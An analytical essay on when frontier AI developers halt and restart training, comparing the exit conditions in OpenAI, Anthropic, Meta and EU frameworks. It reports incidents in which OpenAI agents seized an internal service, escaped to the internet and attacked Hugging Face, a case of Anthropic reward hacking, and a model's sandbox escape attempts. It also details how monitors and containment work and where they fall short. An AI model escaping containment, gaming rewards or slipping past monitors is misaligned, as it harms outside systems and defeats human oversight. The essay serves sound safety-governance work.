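# When a Frontier AI Developer Halts: Criteria for Restarting and Who Decides

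## What a halt is and why restarting needs its own rule

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which levels of dangerous capability or risk call for safeguards or a halt. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Eight of the twelve policies include conditions for halting a model's development, and nine include conditions for halting its deployment.

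A halt is a deliberate stop to some or all training, internal use, testing or release of a model. A restart is the full or partial return of any halted activity. The exit condition is whatever must be true, and shown to be true, before the halted work may restart. Safety frameworks contain much more about starting a halt than about ending one. That mattered little while halts were hypothetical, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their training or testing and then had to decide when to resume.

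### The ladder and the halt threshold

In a safety framework, the developer identifies a few ways a model could cause severe harm, most commonly by helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks or automating AI research. For each, it describes one or more levels of capability and lists safeguards for each level. Safeguards are measures that lower risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what it does, cutting it off from the internet, and guarding its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run). The developer tests its models as it trains them. If a model reaches a level, the safeguards for that level must be in place before further training or release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these rules as if-then commitments and adds that frameworks commonly call for two assessments, one of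 capability before the developer applies safeguards and one of the remaining risk afterwards.

Developers could have defined their thresholds by something other than capability. The *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four large developers founded in 2023, compares the options. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since better methods can produce a risky model with less of it. An explicit limit on risk would be the most direct option. Aviation regulators set such limits, for example a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they rely on accident data and well-understood failure modes, which AI lacks. Another approach starts from a list of intolerable outcomes and tests whether a model would uniquely enable someone to bring one about. Most frameworks use capability, which is easier to measure than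 risk and more closely tied to harm than computing power is.

That choice means a developer can decide to stop based on a measurement of capability alone, but to restart it must judge the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The Forum describes risk as difficult to estimate.

A halt threshold is the level at which the prescribed response is to stop, rather than to apply a listed safeguard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an ordinary threshold, called High, and a halt threshold, called Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, which halts until OpenAI has worked out what they should be. For cyberattacks, Critical means roughly that the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

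An ordinary threshold lists the safeguards a developer needs in order to continue. A developer that is late with one of them may have to halt, but it knows what it is waiting for. A halt threshold has no such list, usually because nobody has yet designed strong enough safeguards. The developer therefore has the least written guidance for its hardest decision, and it may face that decision late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one halt rule because it takes effect only after a model has passed the threshold, so a model with critical capabilities and inadequate safeguards may exist for some time before anyone detects it. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) suggests a partial remedy, a lower "buffer" threshold that prompts action early.

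### What a developer can halt

A developer can stop training a model, stop testing it, stop its own staff and systems from using it (internal deployment), or hold back its release. Each activity carries different dangers. Release gives people who want to misuse a model access to it. Training does not, but METR gives two reasons for halting development as well. Someone may steal weights that the developer cannot yet protect, and some problems, such as a model that only appears to share its developer's aims, can be found and corrected only during training.

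Internal deployment is easy to overlook because it involves no customers. But a model used inside the company may have access to its code, its staff's messages and the wider internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's policy. The policy, *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), therefore treats each stage separately, with containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale for release.

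A halt may need to cover testing, because some tests are themselves risky. To find out whether a model can break into a network, for example, a tester has to encourage it to try. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), which proposes that several developers halt together, compares some of these evaluations to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a pathogen new abilities in order to study it. But testing is also how a developer learns what is dangerous, so halting it cuts off evidence needed for a restart.

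Alaga and Schuett would stop training and fine-tuning of the model that failed its evaluations and of similar models, their deployment, access to similar models already on the market, and the publication of related research. But they also include fine-tuning in what should happen during the halt, as a way of making the model safer. Both positions make sense, so "stop training" is too coarse an instruction, because some training can be part of making the model safer.

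### Threshold halts and incident halts

A threshold halt responds to a finding about what a model can do, and it can happen when nothing has gone wrong. Before restarting, the developer has to ask whether any safeguards are enough for a model with this capability, and there may be none yet. An incident halt responds to an event, such as a model escaping its test environment or attacking a system that nobody had told it to attack. In that case, the developer has to ask whether it has found and fixed the cause.

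OpenAI faced both kinds of case in the summer of 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes OpenAI's new safeguards to two separate developments. OpenAI's models had exploited the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote that Astra had no part in the incident, so Astra is a clear example of a threshold case. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It did so because it could not rule out the Critical level, which shows that a developer can call a threshold halt without being certain that a model has reached the threshold. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training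 after security overhaul* (2026) describes a plain incident halt in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

An incident is evidence about a model's capability as well as a fault to repair, so incident halts can be harder to end than they look. Engineers can locate and fix a configuration error, but a model that found one way out of its enclosure may find another. OpenAI seems to have drawn this lesson from the Hugging Face incident. IT之家 reports its view that developers cannot rely on isolation alone to restrain highly capable models. A developer that halts after an incident should therefore also ask whether the event moves the model up the ladder. If it does, repairing the cause will not be enough to end the halt.

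### Why the trigger does not work in reverse

A developer that halts because a model reached a threshold needs a restart condition other than the model falling back below it, because a halted model does not get weaker. Its weights don't change, so the same test will give much the same result next month. If anything, the measured capability will rise as testers find better prompts, tools and supporting software. For this reason, OpenAI's framework, in the passages that METR reproduces, treats any single measurement as a lower bound.

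A developer that waited for a low score before restarting would wait indefinitely, or until someone produced a low score by other means. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers may, intentionally or not, run evaluations in a way that keeps their models below the threshold. The temptation to do so grows when a score above the threshold is delaying a company's most important training run.

If an incident triggered the halt, the absence of further incidents is too weak a condition for restarting. It is met from the first hour, because the model is not running.

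A developer should halt when its estimate of the risk that remains, given the model's capability and the safeguards around it, is greater than the most risk it will accept. It may restart when the estimate is at or below that limit. If the model's capability stays the same, restarting requires a change in the safeguards, in the developer's estimate of the risk under the same safeguards, or in the limit itself.

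The safeguards, S, can improve, which is the ordinary case. The UK government recommends reassessing the remaining risk after the new measures are in place, because measures chosen in advance may prove too weak.

The estimate, R, can fall because the developer has learned something, even if the model and its safeguards have not changed. Meta's framework allows for this. If a model seems to enable a catastrophic scenario, Meta halts development, reduces the risk as far as it can, and studies whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds some, it reassesses the model and may place it at a lower risk level. This is a legitimate way for a halt to end, but a company that badly wants to restart may go looking for reasons to think the danger is smaller than it thought, so new knowledge needs at least as much scrutiny as a new safeguard.

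A halt can also end because the accepted level of risk, A, has risen. The UK government's document acknowledges that criteria for accepting risk may change over time. A developer might decide that the benefits have grown, or that a competitor has released something similar, so holding back no longer prevents much harm. The model is then as dangerous as when the halt began. Restarting may still be defensible, but the developer should have to say whether it is restarting because the model is now safe or because it now accepts more risk.

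Alaga and Schuett describe the thresholds for stopping and for resuming as essentially two sides of the same coin. This is true of tests that measure risk with the safeguards switched on, but not of tests of bare capability, which most frameworks rely on for the decision to stop. They also suggest that the bar for resuming might be higher than the bar for stopping, with more demanding and more varied evaluations. This is more convincing, because a developer that has spent the halt working on the tests its model failed will tend to pass them, and that pass is weaker evidence than the original failure.

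International law offers few models for a restart rule. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Montreal Protocol, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mainly cover a state that wants to leave before the goal has been reached. Two of Finke's requirements for a good condition also apply to companies. It should be accurate, capturing whether the developer has dealt with the danger, and verifiable, so that people who distrust each other can agree on whether it holds. The two requirements usually conflict. Anyone can check that a model failed to escape in a thousand attempts, but that result may miss the danger that matters. "The risk is acceptable" addresses the danger directly, but two honest experts can disagree about it for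 months.

### Restarting too early and staying stopped too long

Under any exit condition, a developer can restart while the danger remains or stay halted after it has passed. With the same evidence, a stricter condition makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. Reducing the risk of both requires better evidence.

Restarting too early and restarting too late harm different people. If a model resumes work too early and attacks a hospital's network, most of the harm falls on people outside the company, though the developer also loses trust and may face legal action. A halt that lasts too long harms the developer first. Alaga and Schuett mention millions or even billions of dollars in lost revenue, a weaker market position and bad publicity. OpenAI has acknowledged that its September halt put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to a Ukrainian news report, РБК-Україна's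 *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). The public also loses from an overlong halt, but less visibly, since nobody can identify the patients an unbuilt model would have helped. Such a halt may even reduce safety if the halted developer was careful and less careful rivals use the time to catch up.

Whoever decides is likely to be biased toward restarting too early or too late. A developer deciding alone feels the losses from waiting every day but only part of the harm from haste, so it will probably restart too early more often than too late. A regulator or an outside reviewer may wait too long, because the public will blame it for a disaster but seldom for a delay. Alaga and Schuett note that a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a halt in order to catch up. Finke expects some parties to try to meet the letter of a condition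 regardless of its purpose, and recognizes that others may try to keep limits in place after safe development has become possible.

The harm from restarting too early also depends on what restarts. A developer can stop a training run a second time, but it cannot take back weights it has published. The UK government advises developers to use a model in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones. The same reasoning favours a staged restart, in which the developer takes each step only after getting evidence from the previous one.

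### Four candidate exit conditions

Leaving aside the case where a developer simply accepts more risk, there are four main candidates for what should have to happen before a restart:

- New safeguards: the developer adds measures that lower the risk and tests whether they work.
- A safety case: the developer writes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting.
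- External review: people whom the developer does not employ examine the evidence for restarting.
- Regulatory permission: a public authority approves the restart, which would be unlawful without its approval.

A restart rule can combine several steps. A developer might test new safeguards, build a safety case on the results, give the case to outside reviewers and take their findings to a regulator. Alaga and Schuett's proposal has four versions that share most of their steps, and all four require the developer to reach a safety threshold before resuming. They differ mainly in who enforces the halt and who decides whether the threshold has been reached: each developer for itself, the developers together, a shared auditor, or a regulator.

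## What published safety frameworks say about restarting

Whether a developer must take any of these steps before restarting depends first on its own safety framework. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks state the condition for ending a halt in the same sentence that imposes it, usually after "until", "unless" or "before". OpenAI's halt at Critical lasts *until* it has specified certain safeguards, and a model at High needs its safeguards *before* release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeats a 2023 pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models *unless* the company has implemented certain measures.

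### How to read an exit term

The most important word in a restart condition is the verb that says what the developer must do about mitigations. A developer can specify a monitoring system in an afternoon, but building it may take months, and finding out whether it catches anything may take longer. METR describes halt commitments in general as promises to stop if worrying capabilities emerge before the developer can put appropriate mitigations in place. Putting mitigations in place is a stricter requirement than specifying them, and a framework may contain either.

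Exit terms tend to describe the standard that safeguards have to meet with words such as "acceptable", "sufficient" or "appropriate". The reader has to check whether the document defines these words elsewhere, often in an appendix. If it doesn't, the developer will decide what they mean at the time of the restart.

Provisions also differ in which activity they cover. Most of the procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, including its reports, reviews and publication duties, applies to deployments. The duty to publish covers only major deployments, so the framework does not require OpenAI to publish its reasons for resuming a training run.

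Finally, developers revise their frameworks. Anthropic's policy went from version 2.2 in May 2025 to version 3.4 in July 2026. Anyone judging a restart should start with the version in force when the halt began, then check whether the developer has since changed the conditions for ending the halt.

### Which OpenAI text is in force

The latest published version of the *Preparedness Framework* is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before any model reached it. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model without first updating the framework, and linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI had not promised the update, but that is where a reader would have looked for the Critical standard.

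OpenAI had by then announced a revision of its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI itself said only that it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security safeguards together across training and deployment, and it gave no date.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the revision by 4 December 2026. It was still using the old scale in November, when it rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Meanwhile, OpenAI has described new practices in separate posts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run (a stage of training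 in which a model tries tasks and is adjusted according to a score). OpenAI added that it was working on a framework to codify this. *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, offers a starting point for safety standards that several developers could share, which is separate from revising OpenAI's own rules.

A person judging a restart at OpenAI in late 2026 therefore has to combine a framework from April 2025 with several later posts, whose wording does not always match. Under the framework, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports for every deployment in scope. In its November post on managing risk from training to deployment, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, but says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with that group. The newer process covers research and training more fully than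 the framework but is less firm about who must look at the evidence.

OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document sets a lower threshold, including risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

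### The exit terms compared

The table lists the trigger, the halted activity and the exit condition for each of six rules. "No provision" means the published text does not cover that item.

| Rule | Trigger | What stops | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (April 2025): High | Model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm | Release | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |
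| OpenAI, same document: Critical | Model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe threat | Further development | Specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026): remaining risk | Risk above acceptable levels | Deployment | Further mitigations that sufficiently minimise the risk |
| OpenAI, same document: incidents | An AI safety incident | No provision for a halt, only for containing the incident | No provision |
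| Meta, framework in force at METR's survey of December 2025 | Model seems to enable a catastrophic scenario | Development | Reduced risk, or other barriers that would prevent the catastrophe, followed by reassessment |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2 (May 2025, no longer in force) | Model capable of causing catastrophic harm | Training and deployment | Implemented measures that keep risk below acceptable levels |

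OpenAI's two documents treat the same capability differently. The newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was written for regulators. Its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical description from the *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that fits this description triggers a halt to development. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the remaining risk and withholds deployment if the risk is too high. OpenAI may approve continued development if the risk is acceptable, but the framework does not require it to stop development if the risk is not.

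The gap on incidents matters more in practice, because OpenAI halted work after incidents in both July and September 2026. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, response teams contain an incident and investigate its root cause, scope and impact. The company then works on longer-term solutions and may carry out a retrospective. The framework does not make restarting halted work depend on any of these steps. OpenAI's separate incident response plan may contain such a condition, but outsiders cannot hold the company to an internal plan. The *Preparedness Framework* adds only that if there is reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected, OpenAI will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient.

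Anthropic's old pledge had the strongest verb of the six. Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures that will keep risks below ...". A plan for future measures would not have satisfied the pledge. Its weak point was that "acceptable levels" left open how much risk was too much. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) called a voluntary framework.

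The later version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 8 July 2026, centers on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a series of Risk Reports. It has sections on what the reports contain, what Anthropic publishes or redacts, how it selects external reviewers, and what access they get. The Risk Reports are therefore the first place to look for Anthropic's evidence for a restart.

Meta's rule is the only one of these that allows a halt to end because of new knowledge, without a new safeguard. Under OpenAI's Critical clause, a team that came to think a Critical capability was less dangerous than it had feared would have to argue that the model was not at Critical.

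### Who decides, and what the public learns

Only part of OpenAI's decision procedure carries over from releasing a model to restarting work on one.

| | Release at High | Restart of development at Critical | Resumption after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written evidence | A Safeguards Report | None tied to ending the halt | Findings on cause, scope and impact |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Nobody named in the clause; the chief executive or a delegate under the general rule | No provision |
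| What OpenAI publishes | Tests, reasoning and safeguards, for major deployments | No provision | No provision, apart from reports that the law requires |

OpenAI's procedure for a release is fairly detailed. The Safeguards Report lists how severe harm could occur, matches each path to harm with safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work, estimates the remaining risk and notes the limits of the information. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, request more testing or find the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI asks the group to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while reducing the risk. Company leaders make the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

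A developer could use the same report for a restart with few changes. A restart rule could require the report's five contents, with "deployment" replaced by "the activity that is to resume", and require the company to publish a summary. OpenAI has moved in this direction by proposing safety documentation before RL runs, but as of 28 September it described full safety cases as an aspiration.

### The Critical clause

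For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's halt lasts "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The clause for AI self-improvement is the same. The cybersecurity clause adds one word, so that OpenAI has to specify safeguards and "security controls standards". This may be a drafting slip. Read literally, it requires OpenAI to specify only the standards its security controls should follow, whereas the other clauses require it to specify the controls themselves, though not to build them.

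Even the plainer version, read literally, requires only a specification of the safeguards to end the halt. For example, OpenAI might write that any Critical model will train on a network with no route to the internet, and that a second system will check every action the model takes. The halt would end when OpenAI adopted that document, before anyone had built the network or tried to break out of it. The phrase "would meet" supports this reading, since it concerns how the safeguards would perform if they existed.

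Another passage in the framework partly closes the gap by also requiring safeguards for systems at Critical that sufficiently minimise the associated risks *during development*. The most sensible reading of the two provisions together is that a specification lifts the blanket halt, but OpenAI may then develop the model only under safeguards that are good enough. A company under pressure could still cite only the shorter clause, so a drafter should put both parts in one sentence: development stops until the developer has specified the safeguards, put them in place and tested them against a stated standard.

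### Is the clause circular?

Critics object that the condition is circular, because OpenAI writes the standard, designs the safeguards and judges whether they meet it. The framework has an appendix with examples of safeguards and ways to test them for models at High, but nothing equivalent for Critical. As long as the standard is unpublished, the clause amounts to a promise to halt until OpenAI is satisfied with its own safeguards. Outsiders could identify a clear breach only if the company restarted without having specified any safeguards.

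*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, makes a similar complaint about the safeguards sections as a whole. It argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because these sections don't specify how confident OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. The appendix for High supports this criticism. It suggests a test in which attackers train a deliberately hostile model to see whether the monitors catch its harmful behaviour "with a high recall rate", but it doesn't specify whether catching 90 percent or 99.99 percent of harmful actions is high enough.

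The clause leaves the Critical standard undefined, but it isn't quite circular, because OpenAI can still define the standard. If it does so before it has a Critical model, the definition constrains the later decision. If it does so during a halt, the people writing the standard already know which safeguards they have and how much each week of delay costs. Even if they are honest, they may settle on a standard close to what they can meet.

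The best reply is that nobody can specify safeguards for capabilities they haven't seen. A standard written too early might require useless measures or, worse, allow inadequate ones. OpenAI similarly argues that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

OpenAI's experience supports this reply. Under the 2025 appendix, the company could address a given route to harm with one or more of several claims about a model that might act against its developer's wishes. One was that the model could not cause harm because containment and restricted permissions left it no means of doing so. A Critical standard written in 2025 along the same lines would have let OpenAI rely on containment alone for some routes. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that it should not do that with highly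 capable models.

But that reply holds only until the capability appears. OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and from then on it had a model to study. It published some of its answer in *Path to Astra*, which has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. The framework still lacks a general standard against which outsiders could compare those safeguards and the ones for the next Critical model.

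A developer can decide in advance how it will test its safeguards, even if it doesn't yet know which ones will work. It can state who will run the tests, how strong the attackers will be and how long they will have, what failure rate is too high, and what it will publish afterwards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI already identifies a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a threshold it has to reach. If OpenAI published those thresholds before running the tests, it would answer most of the objection without having to predict the design of any safeguard.

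A developer could address much of the remaining difficulty by publishing a provisional standard when a model comes close to the halt threshold, then revising it as it learns more and explaining each change. The lower "buffer" threshold that the UK government recommends would be a good point at which to publish it. The standard might be wrong, but outsiders could see what had changed and judge whether the developer was responding to new evidence or was just impatient.

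### The EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under Commitment 4 of its Safety and Security chapter, a company may proceed with a model only if it judges the model's systemic risks (roughly, large-scale risks to the public) to be acceptable. Otherwise, it must address the risks and assess them again before proceeding.

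This rule applies to restarting as well as stopping. A company that stops because the remaining risk is too high can restart when a new assessment finds the risk acceptable. Because the rule depends on the remaining risk and not on a capability score, a company can use it to end a threshold halt as well as an incident halt.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it follows the Code, describes how it does this in practice. OpenAI sorts capabilities into tiers for each type of risk and considers how likely and how large the harm would be with safeguards in place. It also adds a safety margin. For example, it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had done so. It then records why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification.

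Those conditions are the part most worth copying in a restart rule. If the case for resuming a training run depends on isolation from the internet, the developer can record that the permission lapses as soon as the model reaches an outside server. The staff on duty then know when to stop without reopening the whole argument. OpenAI has a related duty for models covered by the EU AI Act. It must complete a new risk assessment, and update its report on the model as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something such as a serious incident has materially undermined its earlier judgement.

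The objection to OpenAI's Critical clause also applies to the Code, because "acceptable" is as open to interpretation as "Critical standard". The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets no maximum probability of harm. Its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion determine which outcomes count as systemic risks, but a company could accept a one in a thousand chance of such an outcome, or reject a one in a million chance, without contradicting the text. The improvement over the Critical clause is that the company has to put its reasons in writing, so a reviewer or regulator can later challenge them.

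The document also gives little guidance on halted training, because it applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. Most of it may not cover a model that is still in training and months from release.

The newer framework, however, has stricter rules for changes to its own text. OpenAI must publish material changes to it, with a justification, within 30 days. OpenAI promises to review the *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the halt clause, at least once a year, but sets no deadline for announcing changes, so it can change that document with less notice.

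### Are security levels the only concrete restart standard?

Some critics argue that the security levels for model weights are the only substantive restart standard in existing frameworks. RAND, an American research organisation, defined five levels, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both tied their security safeguards to this scale.

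The scale is attractive because each level is defined by the kind of attacker a developer must withstand. If a developer halts because its security is too weak for the model it is training, "reach level 4" is a usable condition for restarting. The developer can hire skilled attackers, give them the resources specified for that level and see whether they can steal the weights. Experts will still disagree about borderline cases, but they will be judging them by the same standard.

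Other parts of the frameworks are more concrete than the critics acknowledge. OpenAI requires security practices for models at High that include multi-factor authentication, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, on-call staff around the clock and audits by outside firms. An auditor could check each of these in a few days. But these requirements specify practices rather than results, so a company could meet all of them and still have its model weights stolen by a skilled enough attacker.

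The requirements that OpenAI described in August 2026 are a stronger counterexample, because they concern what a model might do from inside the company, which has little to do with stolen weights. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which workloads could resume. Under the new isolation rules, the compromise of a single workload or supporting service must not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. Many workloads involving Astra stayed paused until they met the new security requirements, so the requirements were exit conditions in practice.

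OpenAI's monitoring system uses detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step, and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system finds concerning activity. The system pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and testing with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. For Astra, it extended the requirement to every use with tools.

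The claim about security levels is therefore too strong, but OpenAI's August rules have two weaknesses as a restart standard. First, they include response times but no minimum detection rate for the monitors. A system that raised the alarm within five minutes but missed half of all escape attempts would comply. Second, OpenAI published the rules after the halt began, when it already knew what it could build.

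RAND's levels avoid the second weakness, because an outside organisation wrote them before any of the 2026 halts. But they only address model theft. A developer at the highest level could still have had the Hugging Face incident, in which the models carried out the attack and nobody stole one. Developers lack a comparable scale for containment and monitoring that states how capable a model each level should be able to contain, and for how long.

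## Stating what has stopped and what counts as a restart

Even a good containment standard cannot end a halt until staff know which work it applies to. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (2026) describes a case that shows why. OpenAI's agents (models that work through tasks with tools) had gained administrator control of Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages to the company's test environments. On 5 July 2026 responders took the service offline. They then removed a shared credential, blocked the routes the agents had used and brought a rebuilt version online. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July agents exploited a different flaw in the rebuilt service to reach the public internet, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face.

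All the repairs OpenAI lists were to Artifactory. But some of the agents that went back to work had been in training while Artifactory gave them internet access and an improvised message board, and on 8 July they found a new way to build a message board. If OpenAI had written down exactly what it was stopping, someone would have had to ask whether those models and that type of test should return along with Artifactory.

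### Defining the halted work

A scope statement should identify the models, the type and size of the run, the tools and network access it has, and any safety work that may continue.

A model's name is usually too narrow to describe what has stopped. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. Two days later it stopped training and using the main model and models derived from it. It had missed another checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. A developer therefore needs an inventory of checkpoints and derived models before it can claim that a model has stopped.

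Relationships between models also complicate OpenAI's statement that Astra had no part in the incident. On 19 July, a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI's technical report describes this model as a member of Astra's family with different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. This model did not take part in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's statement is accurate. But if a halt covered only "the models involved", staff would have to guess whether closely related models had to stop too.

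The type of run a pause covers matters just as much. OpenAI's two-week pause applied to RL training of its latest models "intended for deployment". The model that did most of the damage in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the damage happened during testing, not training. OpenAI stopped that model separately. If another developer copied only the wording of the two-week pause, its pause would not cover prototypes or tests.

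OpenAI did not give a size for either the "largest planned" run, which it held back, or the "smaller-scale" training that continued. A developer could split a large run into several smaller ones and still comply with that wording. To prevent this, a scope statement could limit the computing power used for each run and for all runs on the same model combined.

Loose wording also makes it hard for outsiders to tell what has stopped. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 18 August that the company had paused "some frontier RL training", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). OpenAI later referred to "certain frontier training (including certain training for Astra)". CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* describes the pause as covering much of the company's model development.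 Nobody could use these descriptions to check whether a particular run had broken the halt.

Safety work is the hardest part of the scope to define. A developer needs some of it to end the halt, and OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first. But the attack on Hugging Face came from a safety test, ExploitGym, which evaluates how well models find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An exemption for "safety research" would have let that test continue.

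It is better to exempt work according to what the model can reach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed RL environments, the sets of tasks and scoring rules used in training, to study how cheating in training affects behaviour. The model tried to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack other systems, but the sandbox and the systems were both simulated, with another language model producing the response to each action. Research on a dangerous model can continue during a halt under conditions like these, whatever the purpose of the research.

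A usable scope statement might read: "We have stopped all RL training and all tests with code execution for model X, its checkpoints and any model trained from them. Containment tests may continue offline, under live monitoring and within a stated compute limit. Any other run on these models, under any name, counts as a restart."

The statement should also specify which checkpoint training may resume from. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking (gaining a high score without doing the task) while training Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and continued from a checkpoint saved before the model learned the behaviour. A developer that resumes from the latest checkpoint may bring back the behaviour that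 caused the halt.

### What each stage of a restart can show

A staged restart is useful only if each stage produces evidence that the developer needs for the next. The activities in scope suggest an order for the stages.

The first stage tests the enclosure. The developer asks a capable model to escape from it, so this stage is already a small restart and needs its own limits. Anthropic advises its testing partners to do this without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, under close human supervision and with an instruction to stop and report any escape. The developer learns which escape routes exist, but little about whether a model would look for them during ordinary work.

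In the second stage, the developer readmits individual workloads, each with only the access it needs. This shows whether the monitors work under ordinary conditions, how many false alarms they raise, whether staff respond in time, and how much computing the safeguards use. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used for monitored inference (running a model). A developer should find out whether the added computing is too much before a large run depends on the monitors.

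Small training runs come third. Training changes the model, so test results from Monday's checkpoint may not hold for Friday's. In a small run, the developer can see whether the model tries to cheat or escape more often as training continues, and whether the developer's alignment measures reduce these attempts.

However, a small run can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model tries to escape in one task in a thousand. A run of 200 tasks would contain no attempts about 82 percent of the time (0.999 to the power of 200), while a run of a million tasks would contain about a thousand. The developer would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one attempt. These figures also assume that the larger run produces a model with the same tendencies, which nobody can guarantee.

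The large run should therefore have its own stages. The developer can set points at which it saves a checkpoint, tests it and decides whether to continue. It should also decide beforehand which results would send it back a stage, because otherwise the stages only determine how quickly everything resumes.

Developers can also stage a restart by unit, such as one environment or team at a time, instead of by size. In April 2026, before its summer incidents, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and required every repaired environment to pass certification again before it could enter another training run. Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy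 work, and set exit criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its usual work. Most teams had met their criteria by early summer.

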